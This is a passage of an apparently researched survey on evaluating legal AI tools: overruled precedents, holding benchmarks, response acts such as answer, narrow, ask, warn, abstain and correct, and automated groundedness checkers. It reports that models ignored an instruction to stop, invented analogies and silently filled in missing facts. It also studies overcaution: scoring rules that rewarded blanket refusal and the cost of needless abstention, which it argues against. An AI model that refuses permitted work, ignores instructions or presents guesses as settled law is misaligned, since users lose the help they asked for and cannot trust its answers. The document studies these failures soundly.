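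Missing nine of 30 precedents that were no longer good law would be a serious fault in a citator. The task was also easier than a citator editor's in one respect, because the researchers had already found the relevant paragraphs. The test used only pairs that a commercial citator had flagged as negative. The flag was wrong for ten of them, and Gemini correctly identified five of those. Ten pairs are far too few to show how often a model would wrongly flag precedents in an ordinary collection of cases, most of which nobody has criticised.

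Commercial citators also cost money, which complicates comparisons between legal tools. Taranukhin and Shwartz warn against comparing a system that has a publisher's treatment records with one that has only public text, unless the report states this difference in access. The second system may interpret the available text just as well and still miss an overruling it could not look up.

### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

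The models behind legal products have changed several times since the Stanford test, and the newer ones do well and score close together on broad collections of legal tasks. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a Thomson Reuters report on a model of the same name, gives scores between 77% and 84% for ten large models on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. Gemma 4, a far smaller model, scored 83%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. When a small model does as well as a leading one, the test is probably no longer hard enough to separate them. The average also covers so many kinds of task that it is a poor measure of whether a model can find a holding.

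CaseHOLD tests something closer to that skill. American judges often follow a citation with a short note in brackets that states what the cited case held. Each CaseHOLD question leaves out one of these notes, and the model must choose the right one from five options. The four wrong options are similarly worded holdings from other citations, so matching words is a poor strategy. The model works from a short excerpt of the later opinion and never has to read the cited judgment. A high score therefore shows that it can tell which holding fits an argument, but not that it can separate a holding from the rest of a long judgment.

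In the usual version, one of the five choices is always right, but a legal tool's search may have missed the relevant case. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) therefore adds a sixth choice, "none of these", and removes the correct holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. A model that always picks the closest match gets all of those questions wrong, just as a research tool would be wrong if it cited the nearest case it found when the relevant one was missing.

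Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether models could recognise misstated holdings. They altered statements of holdings in real appellate briefs and added 300 case summaries that older language models had written from memory, only 42 of which were accurate. A GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases caught 83% of the misrepresentations. This suggests that a model with access to the judgment can now catch many errors like the one in *Robers*. The test did not include cases that were accurately described but no longer good law, so it did not measure whether models can catch errors like the one in *Washington Legal Foundation*.

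Identifying overruled cases remained difficult for the models of 2025, even when they had the text of the overruling decision. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) collected 236 instances in which a majority of the US Supreme Court expressly overruled an earlier decision. They gave each model the full text of the later case, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%.

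Some wrong answers were incomplete. In *Payne v. Tennessee*, the Court overruled two precedents, and a response that named only the second received no credit. Other wrong answers named a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule, or one that did not appear in it. GPT-5 correctly identified about 82% of the overrulings since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882, although the early group had just 17 pairs.

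The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always yes. GPT-5 answered yes 75% of the time and no in 55 instances. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes only 42% of the time, but nearly all its other answers were "unknown". It therefore failed to confirm many overrulings even though it had correctly named the overruled cases in the first test. For someone preparing a brief, "unknown" is less harmful than a confident "no", because it gives them a reason to check a citator, while the "no" may lead them to stop checking.

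When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models answered correctly every time. Answering required only the dates. A tool could compare dates to reject some impossible claims, but dates alone cannot show which of hundreds of later cases changed the law.

Less capable checkers do much worse. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) presents 6,294 plain-language claims about Supreme Court law, each labeled as supported, refuted or overruled. It first used a standard entailment model trained on everyday sentences to find overrulings, but the results were too poor to use. Two sentences can contradict each other because one court made a mistake, because the facts differ, or because a later court changed the rule, and the sentences alone do not show which.

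In a further test, GPT-4o, by then an old model, judged 500 of the claims and named the cases behind its verdicts. It judged 60% of the claims correctly from memory and 57% with web search. Always answering "supported" would have scored 56%. Search lowered the score partly because the model lost credit for naming cases outside a fixed list. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more search will solve the problem of outdated law. The web contains many accurate accounts of overruled cases, but most were written before the overruling.

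A checker can also wrongly reject valid citations. Verma tested several models on small sets of citations, between 17 and 37 in each, from passages that distinguished or criticised another case. Several models rejected valid citations in these passages, even though the criticism was aimed at a different authority. The sets are too small to give reliable rates. A model that has learned to treat words like "reject" and "decline to follow" as warning signs can make this mistake if it doesn't work out which case they refer to.

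### Where statutes outweigh precedent

Even in the United States, a legislature can displace a court's reading of a statute. One of the Stanford questions came from a Supreme Court decision that had found the time limit for certain False Claims Act suits ambiguous. Congress later amended the Act to remove the ambiguity. Lexis+ AI explained that the question's premise was out of date and cited the amended section. Putta and colleagues concede that their benchmark would miss a change like this, because they label a claim as overruled only when a later Supreme Court case displaces it.

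In civil-law countries such as France, Luxembourg and China, codes and statutes are the main source of law, and earlier judgments usually have less formal force. If an answer there rests on a code article, confusing a party's argument with the holding does less damage, but a checker must establish which version of the article was in force, whether a higher-ranking source overrides it and whether the facts meet its conditions. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want each legal system to have its own list of source types. For a civil-law system, the list might include code articles, regulations, constitutional decisions, scholarly commentary and settled lines of judgments.

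They discuss LegalHalBench, a Chinese benchmark of 1,988 questions that scores whether the statutes in an answer exist, whether they are relevant and whether the legal claims are true. They judge that it covers jurisdiction and date only partly, and the status of sources hardly at all. For example, China's Civil Code replaced several older laws in 2021, including the Contract Law. An answer that cited the Contract Law for an agreement signed in 2026 would name a real statute on the right subject, and could pass the first two checks if the checker's library still held the old text.

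Judgments still matter in China. *CLaw* (2025), another Chinese benchmark, tests statutory knowledge and also uses Guiding Cases, decisions that the Supreme People's Court publishes to guide other courts. The model has to identify the main point in dispute and analyse it, and graders compare its analysis with the court's reasoning. The benchmark uses only Guiding Cases because ordinary judgments may be flawed and are often appealed, and higher courts may overturn them. This gives graders a dependable answer key, but a tool that searches ordinary Chinese judgments still has to check whether a higher court has overturned them.

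## How far an answer may go beyond its sources

Most useful legal answers contain claims that no source states word for word. A statute refers to tenants in general, so an answer has to apply it to one tenant's broken heating, and often has to connect one provision to another. The Thomson Reuters definition of groundedness excludes "unsupported extrapolation", but it can't exclude all inference, so a grader has to decide which inferences the sources support.

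One way to tell an inference from an extrapolation is to check which premises the claim needs. It is an inference if it follows from the cited sources and the user's facts, and an extrapolation if it also needs a legal premise that none of the sources contains. An extrapolation can still be useful, but the answer has to state the extra premise.

### Four moves from one set of facts

In the earlier example under the fictional Housing Act, a tenant with no heating posted a written notice of the fault to her landlord on January 21, and he has done nothing. Section 12 requires landlords to keep heating working, and section 30 gives tenants 30 days from the notice to file a claim. Suppose section 3 adds that a posted letter counts as notice on the third day after posting. Suppose also that in *Reed v. Hall*, a fictional case, the state's highest court let a tenant deduct a hotel bill from the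 rent after two weeks without running water, because the flat was unfit to live in.

The answer "Your landlord must repair the heating" applies a stated rule. It relies only on section 12 of the Act and the facts that the person asking is a tenant and that her heating is broken. A grounded answer cites the section and states both facts, so that she can object if either is wrong. For example, she might be a lodger, whom the Act may not protect.

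The answer "You have until February 23 to file" gives a date that does not appear in the Act but follows from combining two provisions. Under section 3, a letter posted on January 21 counts as notice on January 24, and section 30 allows 30 days from then. The answer should cite both sections and show the calculation, because a reader with only section 30 would probably count from the posting date and get February 20. The date also depends on section 3 applying to notices from tenants. If it covered only notices from landlords, the answer would combine two real provisions into a rule that does not exist.

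"You can move to a hotel and deduct the bill" extends *Reed* by analogy, adding the premise that a flat without heat in winter is unfit in the same way as a flat without water. That argument is reasonable, but *Reed* did not decide it. Suppose a lower court has since refused a deduction to a tenant whose heating had failed, because portable heaters kept the flat usable. Under Taranukhin and Shwartz's conditions for good-faith arguments, the answer has to label the extension as an argument and disclose that ruling. A grounded answer could read: "*Reed* allowed a deduction when a flat had no running water. You could argue that a flat without heat is just as unfit, but a lower court rejected a similar claim where portable heaters were enough." This answer would be grounded even if the tenant lost, because it does not present the extension as settled law.

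The statement "Tenants can deduct their costs whenever a landlord neglects repairs" generalises from a narrow holding. It omits that the tenant in *Reed* had no water for two weeks and that the court found the flat unfit to live in. A grounded answer includes the facts on which the ruling depended, or cites later cases that extended it. It can be hard to judge how broadly the holding applies, because the court's stated reason, that the flat was unfit, covers more than a lack of water. Lawyers in the next case may well argue about this. The answer can offer the broader reading, but it should say that this is an interpretation.

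An answer can overextend a statute or court rule in the same way. One question in the Taranukhin and Shwartz pilot is whether the deadline in Bankruptcy Rule 8002 is jurisdictional. According to the faulty answer, the court has no power to hear a late appeal because the rule sets a deadline. The rule does set the deadline, but the governing statute and case law determine whether missing it removes the court's power.

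### Analogies without a basis

Language models sometimes draw an analogy when the cases have nothing relevant in common. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on trade secret disputes. They described each case as a list of factors, which are typical facts that favour one side, such as the security measures a company took. Each model had to argue both sides by comparing a new dispute with two precedents.

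In 30 sets of cases, the new dispute shared no factors with either precedent, and the models had instructions to stop if they found no shared factors. GPT-4o stopped in 87% of the sets. Four other models stopped in between 3% and 57%, and the remaining three never stopped. One model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no shared factors, then wrote that there were two.

The arguments mostly used real facts from the cases. For the three models that never stopped, the number of invented or misplaced factors was 12% to 15% of the number supplied. A tool that checked each stated fact against the case files would therefore have passed much of the text, even though the arguments' comparisons had no basis. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow the instruction better.

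### Silent and conflicting sources

When a search finds nothing on a point, a system can report that: "I found no decision on heating in the cases I searched." "No court has decided this" is a much broader claim, because one missed case would make it false. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose tests that leave a controlling exception out of the retrieved documents. A good system would avoid broad claims and warn the user about the limits of its search.

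Ranking the courts resolves some conflicts between sources, but not a circuit split on which the user's own circuit has not ruled. Taranukhin and Shwartz would give credit to an answer that reports such a conflict and penalise one that advises the user as if one side were settled law. They also want benchmarks to preserve expert graders' disagreements about unsettled law instead of forcing the graders to agree.

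An answer that takes one side of an unsettled question can still look well grounded. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 questions from federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They put each question 20 times to three leading models of the time, with settings meant to make the answers repeatable. Claude 3.5 did not always pick the same winner on 11% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to each argument. A user who asked only once would not have known that another run could favour the other side.

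*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that lawyers can measure this uncertainty and use it to decide when to be sceptical. It reanalyses another scholar's test of GPT-4.1 on five contested legal scenarios. The model changed its verdict in at most 3% of 2,000 rephrasings in two scenarios, and in between 28% and 52% in another two. A research tool could therefore run the same question several times and warn the user if the answers differ.

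Consistent answers do not show that the law is settled. Claude 3.5 chose the same winner all 20 times on 89% of the questions, although the judges had disagreed on every one of those questions. The three models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, but with the court's decision only 46% to 54% of the time. A second model's agreement may therefore reflect only a tendency that the models share.

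### Whether hard cases have right answers

Legal philosophers disagree about whether such questions have right answers before a court decides them. In a 1958 article, H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but whether it covers roller skates is debatable. He developed the point in *The Concept of Law* (1961). According to a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, Hart thought the law determines only some outcomes and judges need discretion in hard cases.

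Ronald Dworkin replied in "The Model of Rules" (1967) that the law contains principles as well as rules. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a man who had murdered his grandfather and stood to inherit under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongdoing.

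Dworkin concluded that even hard cases have right answers. According to the Australian legal journal Hearsay, his later theory held that the right answer follows from the best interpretation of the legal materials, guided partly by moral judgment. Dworkin imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who would always find that answer. Ordinary judges have less time and talent and may get it wrong.

On Hart's view, the law may not yet determine whether the tenant can deduct her hotel bill, in which case a confident "yes" would state a rule that does not exist. On Dworkin's view, "yes" may already be right, but a grader could not confirm it by looking it up. On either view, the answer should present her right to deduct the bill as an argument, so the dispute makes little difference to the writer.

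The disagreement between Dworkin and Hart matters more to someone designing a test. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured accuracy by whether a model picked the side that had won in court. Dworkin would treat the court's decision as at least some evidence of the right answer, but on Hart's view the judges may have made new law, in which case a model that matched them only predicted the outcome correctly. Labeling a question "unsettled" avoids the problem because the label means only that current authority does not resolve the question.

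Presenting a contested reading as an argument also lets the reader challenge it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) considers whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a ban on vehicles in a park. A judge would compare the plausible meanings and give public reasons for choosing one, so others could criticise or appeal the decision. A model may instead present one meaning as a fact about language and omit the alternatives the parties are arguing over.

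### Six response acts and how to score them

An answer that reaches the limit of its sources does not have to choose between guessing and refusing. Taranukhin and Shwartz list six acts that a response can combine:

| Act | When it earns credit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Authority supports the claim in the user's situation | "Your landlord must repair the heating", citing section 12 |
| Narrow | Authority supports only part of what the user asked | "*Reed* allows a deduction if a flat has no running water" |
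| Ask | A missing fact would change the answer or the source that governs it | "Where do you live, and when did you give notice?" |
| Warn | The user could make a harmful mistake even if the answer is partly right | "You could face eviction if a court rejects the deduction" |
| Abstain | Authority supports no useful claim on the point | "I can't tell you whether a court would allow this" |
| Correct | The question contains a false legal premise | "Justice Ginsburg did not dissent. She joined the majority" |

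In the pilot, for example, a tenant asks how many days she has to file a claim over broken heating but doesn't say where she lives. The approved response says that the deadline depends on her location and other details, offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks for her location and the date of her notice. Abstaining means declining only the unsupported conclusion, so the system can still help with the rest.

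To score a response, graders compare its acts with the acts that experts consider appropriate. Precision is the share of the response's acts that the experts wanted, and recall is the share of the wanted acts that the response contains. The F1 score combines them:

- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the experts wanted a response to narrow, ask and warn, but it answered outright and asked for the user's location. One of its two acts was wanted, so precision is 1/2. It included one of the three wanted acts, so recall is 1/3, and F1 is 40%. Across a whole test, Taranukhin and Shwartz would report both micro F1, which pools all the acts, and macro F1, which gives each of the six types of act equal weight so that rare ones, such as correcting a premise, still count.

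The veto described earlier would reduce the 40% to zero if the outright answer presented an unsupported deadline as settled law. Taranukhin and Shwartz also cap the credit for a response that asks a useful question but overclaims, or that refuses to answer at all when the sources support a narrower answer. They have not yet measured how often two experts would choose the same acts for a question.

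Models often answer without requesting missing facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on legal help for people without lawyers, cites a 2025 study in which, 41% of the time, models silently filled in facts the user had left out and then answered. It also cites a finding from *AbstentionBench* (2025) that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. Neither study focused on law. *AbstentionBench* counts pointing out a problem with the question as abstaining, so its scores do not separate useful corrections from plain refusals.

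### Why blanket refusal is a failure

Some scoring rules reward refusal. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early study of legal hallucinations, counted abstentions as non-hallucinations, so a tool that refused every question would have had a perfect score. The models rarely abstained on most of its tasks, so the rule probably had little effect on most results. Magesh and colleagues avoided the problem by counting most refusals as incomplete answers. They gave that label to more than half of the responses from Ask Practical Law AI.

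Franzone and colleagues penalise both unsupported answers and needless refusals in the data they use to train models that judge answers. When the supporting passage is present, they prefer any attempt at an answer to a refusal. They then compare the attempts for faithfulness, correctness and completeness, in that order. Their labels have no category for a response that answers part of the question and declines the rest.

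Refusals also tend to be short, so a model trained on such pairs may learn to favour responses of a certain length instead of learning when to refuse. Training on the original legal pairs raised one model's accuracy at picking the better response from 59% to only 62%. After the researchers rewrote refusals and faulty responses to make the lengths more similar, training raised accuracy to 82%.

Making a system more cautious usually means losing some good answers. *Commit or Abstain?* adds a "none of these" option to a choice of holdings. When the right holding was missing, six text-generating models still picked a wrong one between 38% and 86% of the time. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so 30% of the time. But when the right holding was present, Jev wrongly chose "none" 26% of the time, compared with less than 8% for each of the text-generating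 models. The paper tested mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models might do better.

The researchers then accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if another probability model agreed with it, and sent the rest to a person for review. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The paper scores this trade-off as *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews, where *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. By this formula, requiring agreement is better when *k* is above about 1.1.

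The researchers know of no measured value of *k* for legal research, but for a lawyer it is surely higher than that. A wrong citation can lead to sanctions, while an unnecessary review means time spent looking something up. A tenant with no lawyer, though, may have nobody to do the review, so each unnecessary abstention may leave her without an answer.

### Background knowledge

Answers also rely on general knowledge that their documents do not contain, such as the fact that the VA is a federal agency. A checker that accepts only what is in the retrieved documents will flag true general knowledge as hallucination, but one that relies on the documents less will miss some real errors. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Domain Reliance Paradox".

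They built a checker for chatbots that advise Indian consumers on complaints, and tried to balance the two risks in four steps:

1. The system retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot used, in case the chatbot's search missed the source of a true statement.
2. A language model summarises the earlier conversation, because some facts come from the user.
3. The model lists statements in the reply that contradict the documents and conversation or lack support in them.
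4. The model discards mistaken flags, rates the rest from 1 to 5 for severity and keeps only those rated 4 or 5.

In one conversation, a user asked about consumer courts in the Indian state of Tripura. The checker first flagged the location of the state commission, two phone numbers and the closing offer of further help. It rated the location 4, the phone numbers 5 and the offer 1, so it dropped the offer.

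The researchers tested the checker on 115 conversations between legal experts and a basic chatbot, and compared it with two existing checkers. Precision is the share of a checker's flags that were right, and recall is the share of real hallucinations it caught.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 31% | 97% | 46% |
| HHEM 2.1 | 28% | 98% | 43% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | 55% | 81% | 65% |
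| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54% | 94% | 69% |

HalluDetect's F1 score was 22.47 percentage points higher than LettuceDetect's, which the paper reports as beating the existing checkers by 22.47%. Nearly half of HalluDetect's flags were still wrong. The Llama version also missed 19% of the hallucinations, compared with 3% for LettuceDetect. The paradox predicts this increase in missed hallucinations when the check is relaxed.

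Some of HalluDetect's gain over the other checkers may come from the grading rules. The graders were instructed to allow common-sense advice and never to count India's National Consumer Helpline number as a hallucination. HalluDetect's prompts contained similar exceptions, but the researchers had not adapted the other checkers, which were general tools, to these rules.

Anaokar and colleagues also used HalluDetect to compare five chatbot designs in 30 simulated conversations each. The basic chatbot averaged 0.82 flagged hallucinations per turn. A version in which the model played a receptionist, a paralegal, a lawyer and a drafter, each handling part of the work, averaged 0.42. Many of the checker's flags are wrong, so these figures are better for ranking the designs than for estimating their error rates.

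The exceptions in the prompts are risky for legal advice because they allow the checker to accept a plausible action or remedy that the documents do not mention, unless the documents contradict it. "You can deduct the hotel bill from your rent" is a plausible remedy, and a tenant who wrongly relied on it could be evicted. The prompts are much stricter about contact details, which need support in the documents even if they are correct. The checker still missed a false address for an Air India office in Bangalore and wrongly flagged an email address that the user had supplied.

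It is better to base an exception on a statement's consequences than on its plausibility. If the tenant might act on a statement, the system should search for a source. If it finds none, it should remove the statement or tell her that the statement is unconfirmed.

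## Machine checks of an answer against the supplied text

Lawyers can't check every answer a legal tool writes, so developers use software to compare answers with the documents the model received. These checks measure textual groundedness. They can detect where an answer departs from those documents, but not whether the search returned the right ones.

A checker has to catch errors like the one in the litigation-hold example from Trautmann and colleagues. Suppose the search returned a sentence with the correct rule, that the duty to preserve documents lasts until the lawsuit is over or the party no longer has reason to expect one. The altered answer replaces the second condition with a motion to dismiss the case. A defendant who relied on this answer might start deleting emails on the day it filed the motion, while the case was still open.

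### Comparing sentence with sentence

The simplest checkers measure similarity, in four steps:

1. Split the answer and the documents into sentences.
2. Convert each sentence into an embedding.
3. For each sentence in the answer, find the closest sentence in the documents.
4. Combine the sentence scores into one score, and pass the answer if it is above a set threshold.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is:

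- **Cosine similarity** = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two embedding vectors and adds the products, and the denominator corrects for the vectors' magnitudes. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

The altered litigation-hold sentence has the same subject as the source and shares most of its words, so it scores well. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because an accurate paraphrase can differ from the source more than a harmful edit does. Some checkers count shared runs of characters instead of comparing embeddings, which gives higher scores to exact quotation. They too can score a correct paraphrase below a copied sentence with one wrong phrase.

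An entailment model suits the task better. It is usually fairly small, and it can detect contradiction as well as support. Given the source sentence and the altered answer, a good one should distinguish filing a motion from having no reason to expect a lawsuit.

Many of these checkers, though, compare the answer with one source sentence at a time, so they can miss support that is spread across several. The tenant's deadline of February 23 followed from two sections of the fictional Housing Act. Neither section entails the date by itself, so a sentence-by-sentence checker would flag the correct answer as unsupported.

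The rule for combining scores can also hide errors. A method that Trautmann and colleagues call ContextNLI gives each answer sentence the lowest contradiction score it receives from any source sentence. A source sentence about court fees contradicts nothing in the litigation-hold answer, so the method can keep that sentence's low score and discard the high score from a source sentence that does contradict the answer.

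### Asking a language model

A developer can also give a large language model the question, the documents and the answer, and ask whether the documents support the answer. The model processes all of this text together, so it can combine two sections of a statute. But it returns a single verdict on what may be a long answer, so a reader who sees "ungrounded" still has to find the unsupported sentence.

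Other methods break the job into smaller ones. The version of DeepEval that Trautmann and colleagues tested calls a model three times:

1. The model lists the claims in the source documents.
2. It lists the claims in the answer.
3. It compares the two lists and looks for claims in the answer that the source claims do not support.

For the altered answer, the second list would include "the duty ends when the party files a motion to dismiss", and the third step should find the conflict. The answer fails if any of its claims contradicts a source claim, so an invented detail that the documents don't mention might pass. The first step is another weak point, because any exception the model leaves out of its list of source claims is missing from the comparison.

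RefChecker divides the answer more finely, into triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (duty, ends at, motion to dismiss). A model then checks each triplet against the full set of documents, so it must read them 20 times for an answer with 20 triplets. Triplets also have little room for conditions. For example, a rule that lets a tenant deduct repair costs only with the landlord's consent could become (tenant, may deduct, repair costs).

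### Asking the same question again

Another method, SelfCheckGPT, checks the answer against other answers from the same system rather than against the documents. The system answers the question several more times with more randomness, and an entailment model estimates how likely each sentence of the first answer is to contradict each new answer. A sentence's score is the average of those estimates, and the answer's score is that of its highest-scoring sentence. If five new answers all give the correct rule on preserving documents, the altered sentence will conflict with all five.

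This works when errors are random, but a model that misreads a passage once may misread it every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated judgments on ContractNLI, a collection of nondisclosure agreements with fixed statements about each one. The model has to label each statement as entailed by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned. The researchers asked each of four models about one statement per contract, for 93 contracts, 12 times, varying what else was in the request. When Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same label all 12 times, it was right 92% of the time. For the decision model Jev, the figure was 80%, although Jev was the most consistent of the four.

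In a separate set of 30 statements, GPT-6 Astra gave the same label every time for 28, and six of those 28 labels were wrong. These models were labelling statements rather than writing answers, but the same problem applies to both tasks. Repetition can reveal a model's uncertainty, but a misreading that the model repeats every time will look like reliable knowledge.

### The Thomson Reuters benchmark of 2024

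Trautmann and colleagues made an early comparison of these methods on legal answers. They collected 573 questions that staff had put to Casetext's research tool during sales demonstrations, expert testing and engineering work. GPT-4 had written the original answers from retrieved cases, statutes and commentary, and legal professionals had verified that the documents supported them. To get ungrounded answers, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to make subtle changes to the grounded ones, which left most sentences unchanged. This gave 1,558 responses in total, of which 316 formed the final test set.

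The table gives the test results as macro-F1, the average of a method's F1 scores on grounded and ungrounded answers. Guessing at random would score about 0.5.

| Kind of check | Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.493 |
| Similarity | Shared runs of 21 characters | 0.379 |
| Entailment | FactKB | 0.508 |
| Entailment | Vectara's HEM, versions 1 and 2 | 0.592 and 0.562 |
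| Entailment | ContextNLI | 0.600 |
| Entailment | A model trained on this dataset | 0.615 |
| Direct question | Lynx, a model built to detect hallucinations | 0.597 |
| Direct question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.712 |
| Direct question | GPT-4o | 0.755 |
| Claim checking | RefChecker, with two Claude 3 models | 0.435 and 0.386 |
| Claim checking | DeepEval, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.774 |
| Repeated answers | SelfCheckGPT | 0.661 |

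Cosine similarity was no better than a coin toss. The character-matching method put nearly every answer in the same class, which is why it scored even lower. Claim checking produced both the best result and two of the worst, so splitting an answer into claims does not by itself make a checker accurate. (RefChecker is also the program that missed six of the seven contradictions in the GDPR test described earlier.)

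The paper's headline score of 0.80 for DeepEval comes from the development set, which the researchers used to tune the methods. On the test set, DeepEval's lead over simply asking GPT-4o was about four responses out of 316, and it took 26.1 seconds per response, compared with 2.2 for GPT-4o. A lawyer waiting for an answer would notice the extra 24 seconds far more than the small gain in accuracy, but either method would be fast enough for an overnight audit of last month's answers.

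All of these models are now old, and speed and price have changed a great deal. In *Commit or Abstain?*, a decision model called pplx-decider scored 88.1% on the ordinary version of CaseHOLD, against 88.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, at about one fifty-fifth of the cost. Choosing a holding from a list is a narrower task than checking an answer, but at that price a developer could afford to check every sentence. The benchmark's scores are mostly of historical interest, but its design matters more because later tests have copied parts of it.

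The test's main weakness is its edited answers, which GPT-4o made by inserting a wrong detail into an otherwise sound answer. A real tool is more likely to mistake a losing argument for the holding, as in *Robers*, or to rely on a passage that omits an exception. A checker that is good at noticing inserted details may be poor at noticing a misreading. The paper also reports no human check of the edits, so some may have changed the wording without changing the meaning, and the test would still count those answers as ungrounded.

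The edits probably also make SelfCheckGPT look better at detecting errors than it is. The new answers came from the original prompt, which had produced the good answer, so they would tend to conflict with a sentence that GPT-4o altered later. An error the answering tool made itself would be more likely to recur in the new answers.

Each response also has a single yes-or-no label for groundedness. The average response has about five sentences, and one wrong sentence gets the whole response labelled ungrounded, whether the error is a wrong deadline that could lose a lawsuit or a misspelt doctrine. Trautmann and colleagues acknowledge that real responses often mix grounded and ungrounded content.

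The test scores make the checkers look more useful than they would be in practice, because about half of the test responses were ungrounded. Suppose that in real use only one answer in ten is ungrounded, and that a checker correctly judges 77% of grounded answers and 77% of ungrounded ones. Among 1,000 answers, it would flag 77 of the 100 ungrounded answers and 207 of the 900 grounded ones. Nearly three in four of its warnings would be false, so lawyers would soon stop reading them.

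### Six error types that blur the criterion

Trautmann and colleagues also sorted the errors into six types. The last column below shows how often DeepEval misjudged responses of each type in the development set.

| Error type | Example in the paper | Misjudged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factual inaccuracy | *Brown v. Board of Education* dates from 1964 | 12 of 59 |
| Contextual misinterpretation | *Miranda* rights apply to a civil tax dispute | 1 of 9 |
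| Procedural error | Jury selection comes after opening statements | 1 of 5 |
| Reasoning error | All searches without a warrant are unconstitutional | 2 of 15 |
| Misattribution | Justice Scalia wrote the majority opinion in *Obergefell* | 0 of 1 |
| Terminological error | "Habeas corpus" is the right to a speedy trial | 2 of 3 |

Anyone who knows some American law can see that these statements are factually wrong without opening a document. *Brown* was decided in 1954, and Justice Kennedy wrote the majority opinion in *Obergefell*. The paper's definition of groundedness, however, concerns the supplied text. If a retrieved article misprinted the date of *Brown* as 1964, an answer that repeated the misprint would be textually grounded. If no document gave the date, the correct "1954" would be ungrounded.

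The main scores don't depend on this list, because the grounded and ungrounded labels come from the editing process. The counts by error type do depend on it, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned the types by choosing from the list. The two models chose exactly the same types for only 29% of the responses. A model given these examples may well look for false statements, and would then be checking the answer against its own training data. The same risk arises whenever a developer asks a language model to judge groundedness without making clear in the prompt that a true statement can be ungrounded.

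### Comparing graphs

Similarity checkers are especially bad at noticing when one name replaces another, because "Westfield Properties" and "Parkview Realty" play the same part in a sentence. Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, built a checker around names and the connections between them. It works as follows:

1. Software finds the entities in the documents, the question and the answer. These are people, organisations, dates, legal provisions and the like.
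2. A small language model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, extracts relations as triplets, for example "tenant – pays – landlord".
3. The program builds a graph for each text, with entities as points and relations as arrows between them.
4. It compares the answer's graph with the graphs of the documents and the question.

Two scores come out of the comparison:

- **Entity grounding** = entities in the answer that also appear in the documents or question ÷ all entities in the answer
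- **Relation preservation** = relations in the answer that match one in the documents or question ÷ all relations in the answer

The combined score is *α* × entity grounding + (1 − *α*) × relation preservation. The researchers tested different values of *α* and usually chose about 0.7.

Under an invented lease, the tenant, Cole, pays Westfield $2,000 a month. The table shows scores for three one-sentence answers, each treated as a single payment relation between the two parties.

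| Answer | Entity grounding | Relation preservation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole pays Westfield $2,000 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| Cole pays Parkview $2,000 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0.47 |
| Westfield pays Cole $2,000 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0.70 |

Reversing who pays whom is the worse mistake, but it lowers the score less because every name still appears in the lease. In a longer answer with nine correct relations and this one reversed, the combined score would be 0.97. A user who wants to catch reversed obligations should therefore look at the unmatched relations themselves. The program can list them, which is an advantage over a similarity score.

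Noël and colleagues tested the method on 550 question-and-answer pairs from 25 commercial leases and another 550 from 25 appeal judgments. They made false versions by swapping entities and introducing contradictions, such as sums that don't add up. They report AUC, the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

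| Test | HalluGraph | Entailment model | BERTScore (word-embedding similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease questions | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Case law questions | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Control: coral biology | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Control: economics | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The near-perfect scores come from the controls, which are artificial texts with a clear structure. On leases, an ordinary entailment model did almost as well as the graph method. The case law result is the most interesting because the graph method had a clear lead there, on judgments full of names and citations. But the false answers relied heavily on swapped entities, which is the error that entity grounding measures. Entity grounding alone reached an AUC of 0.87 on the legal tasks, while relation preservation alone reached 0.65. The litigation-hold edit changes no name or date, so catching it would depend mainly on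 relation preservation, the weaker score.

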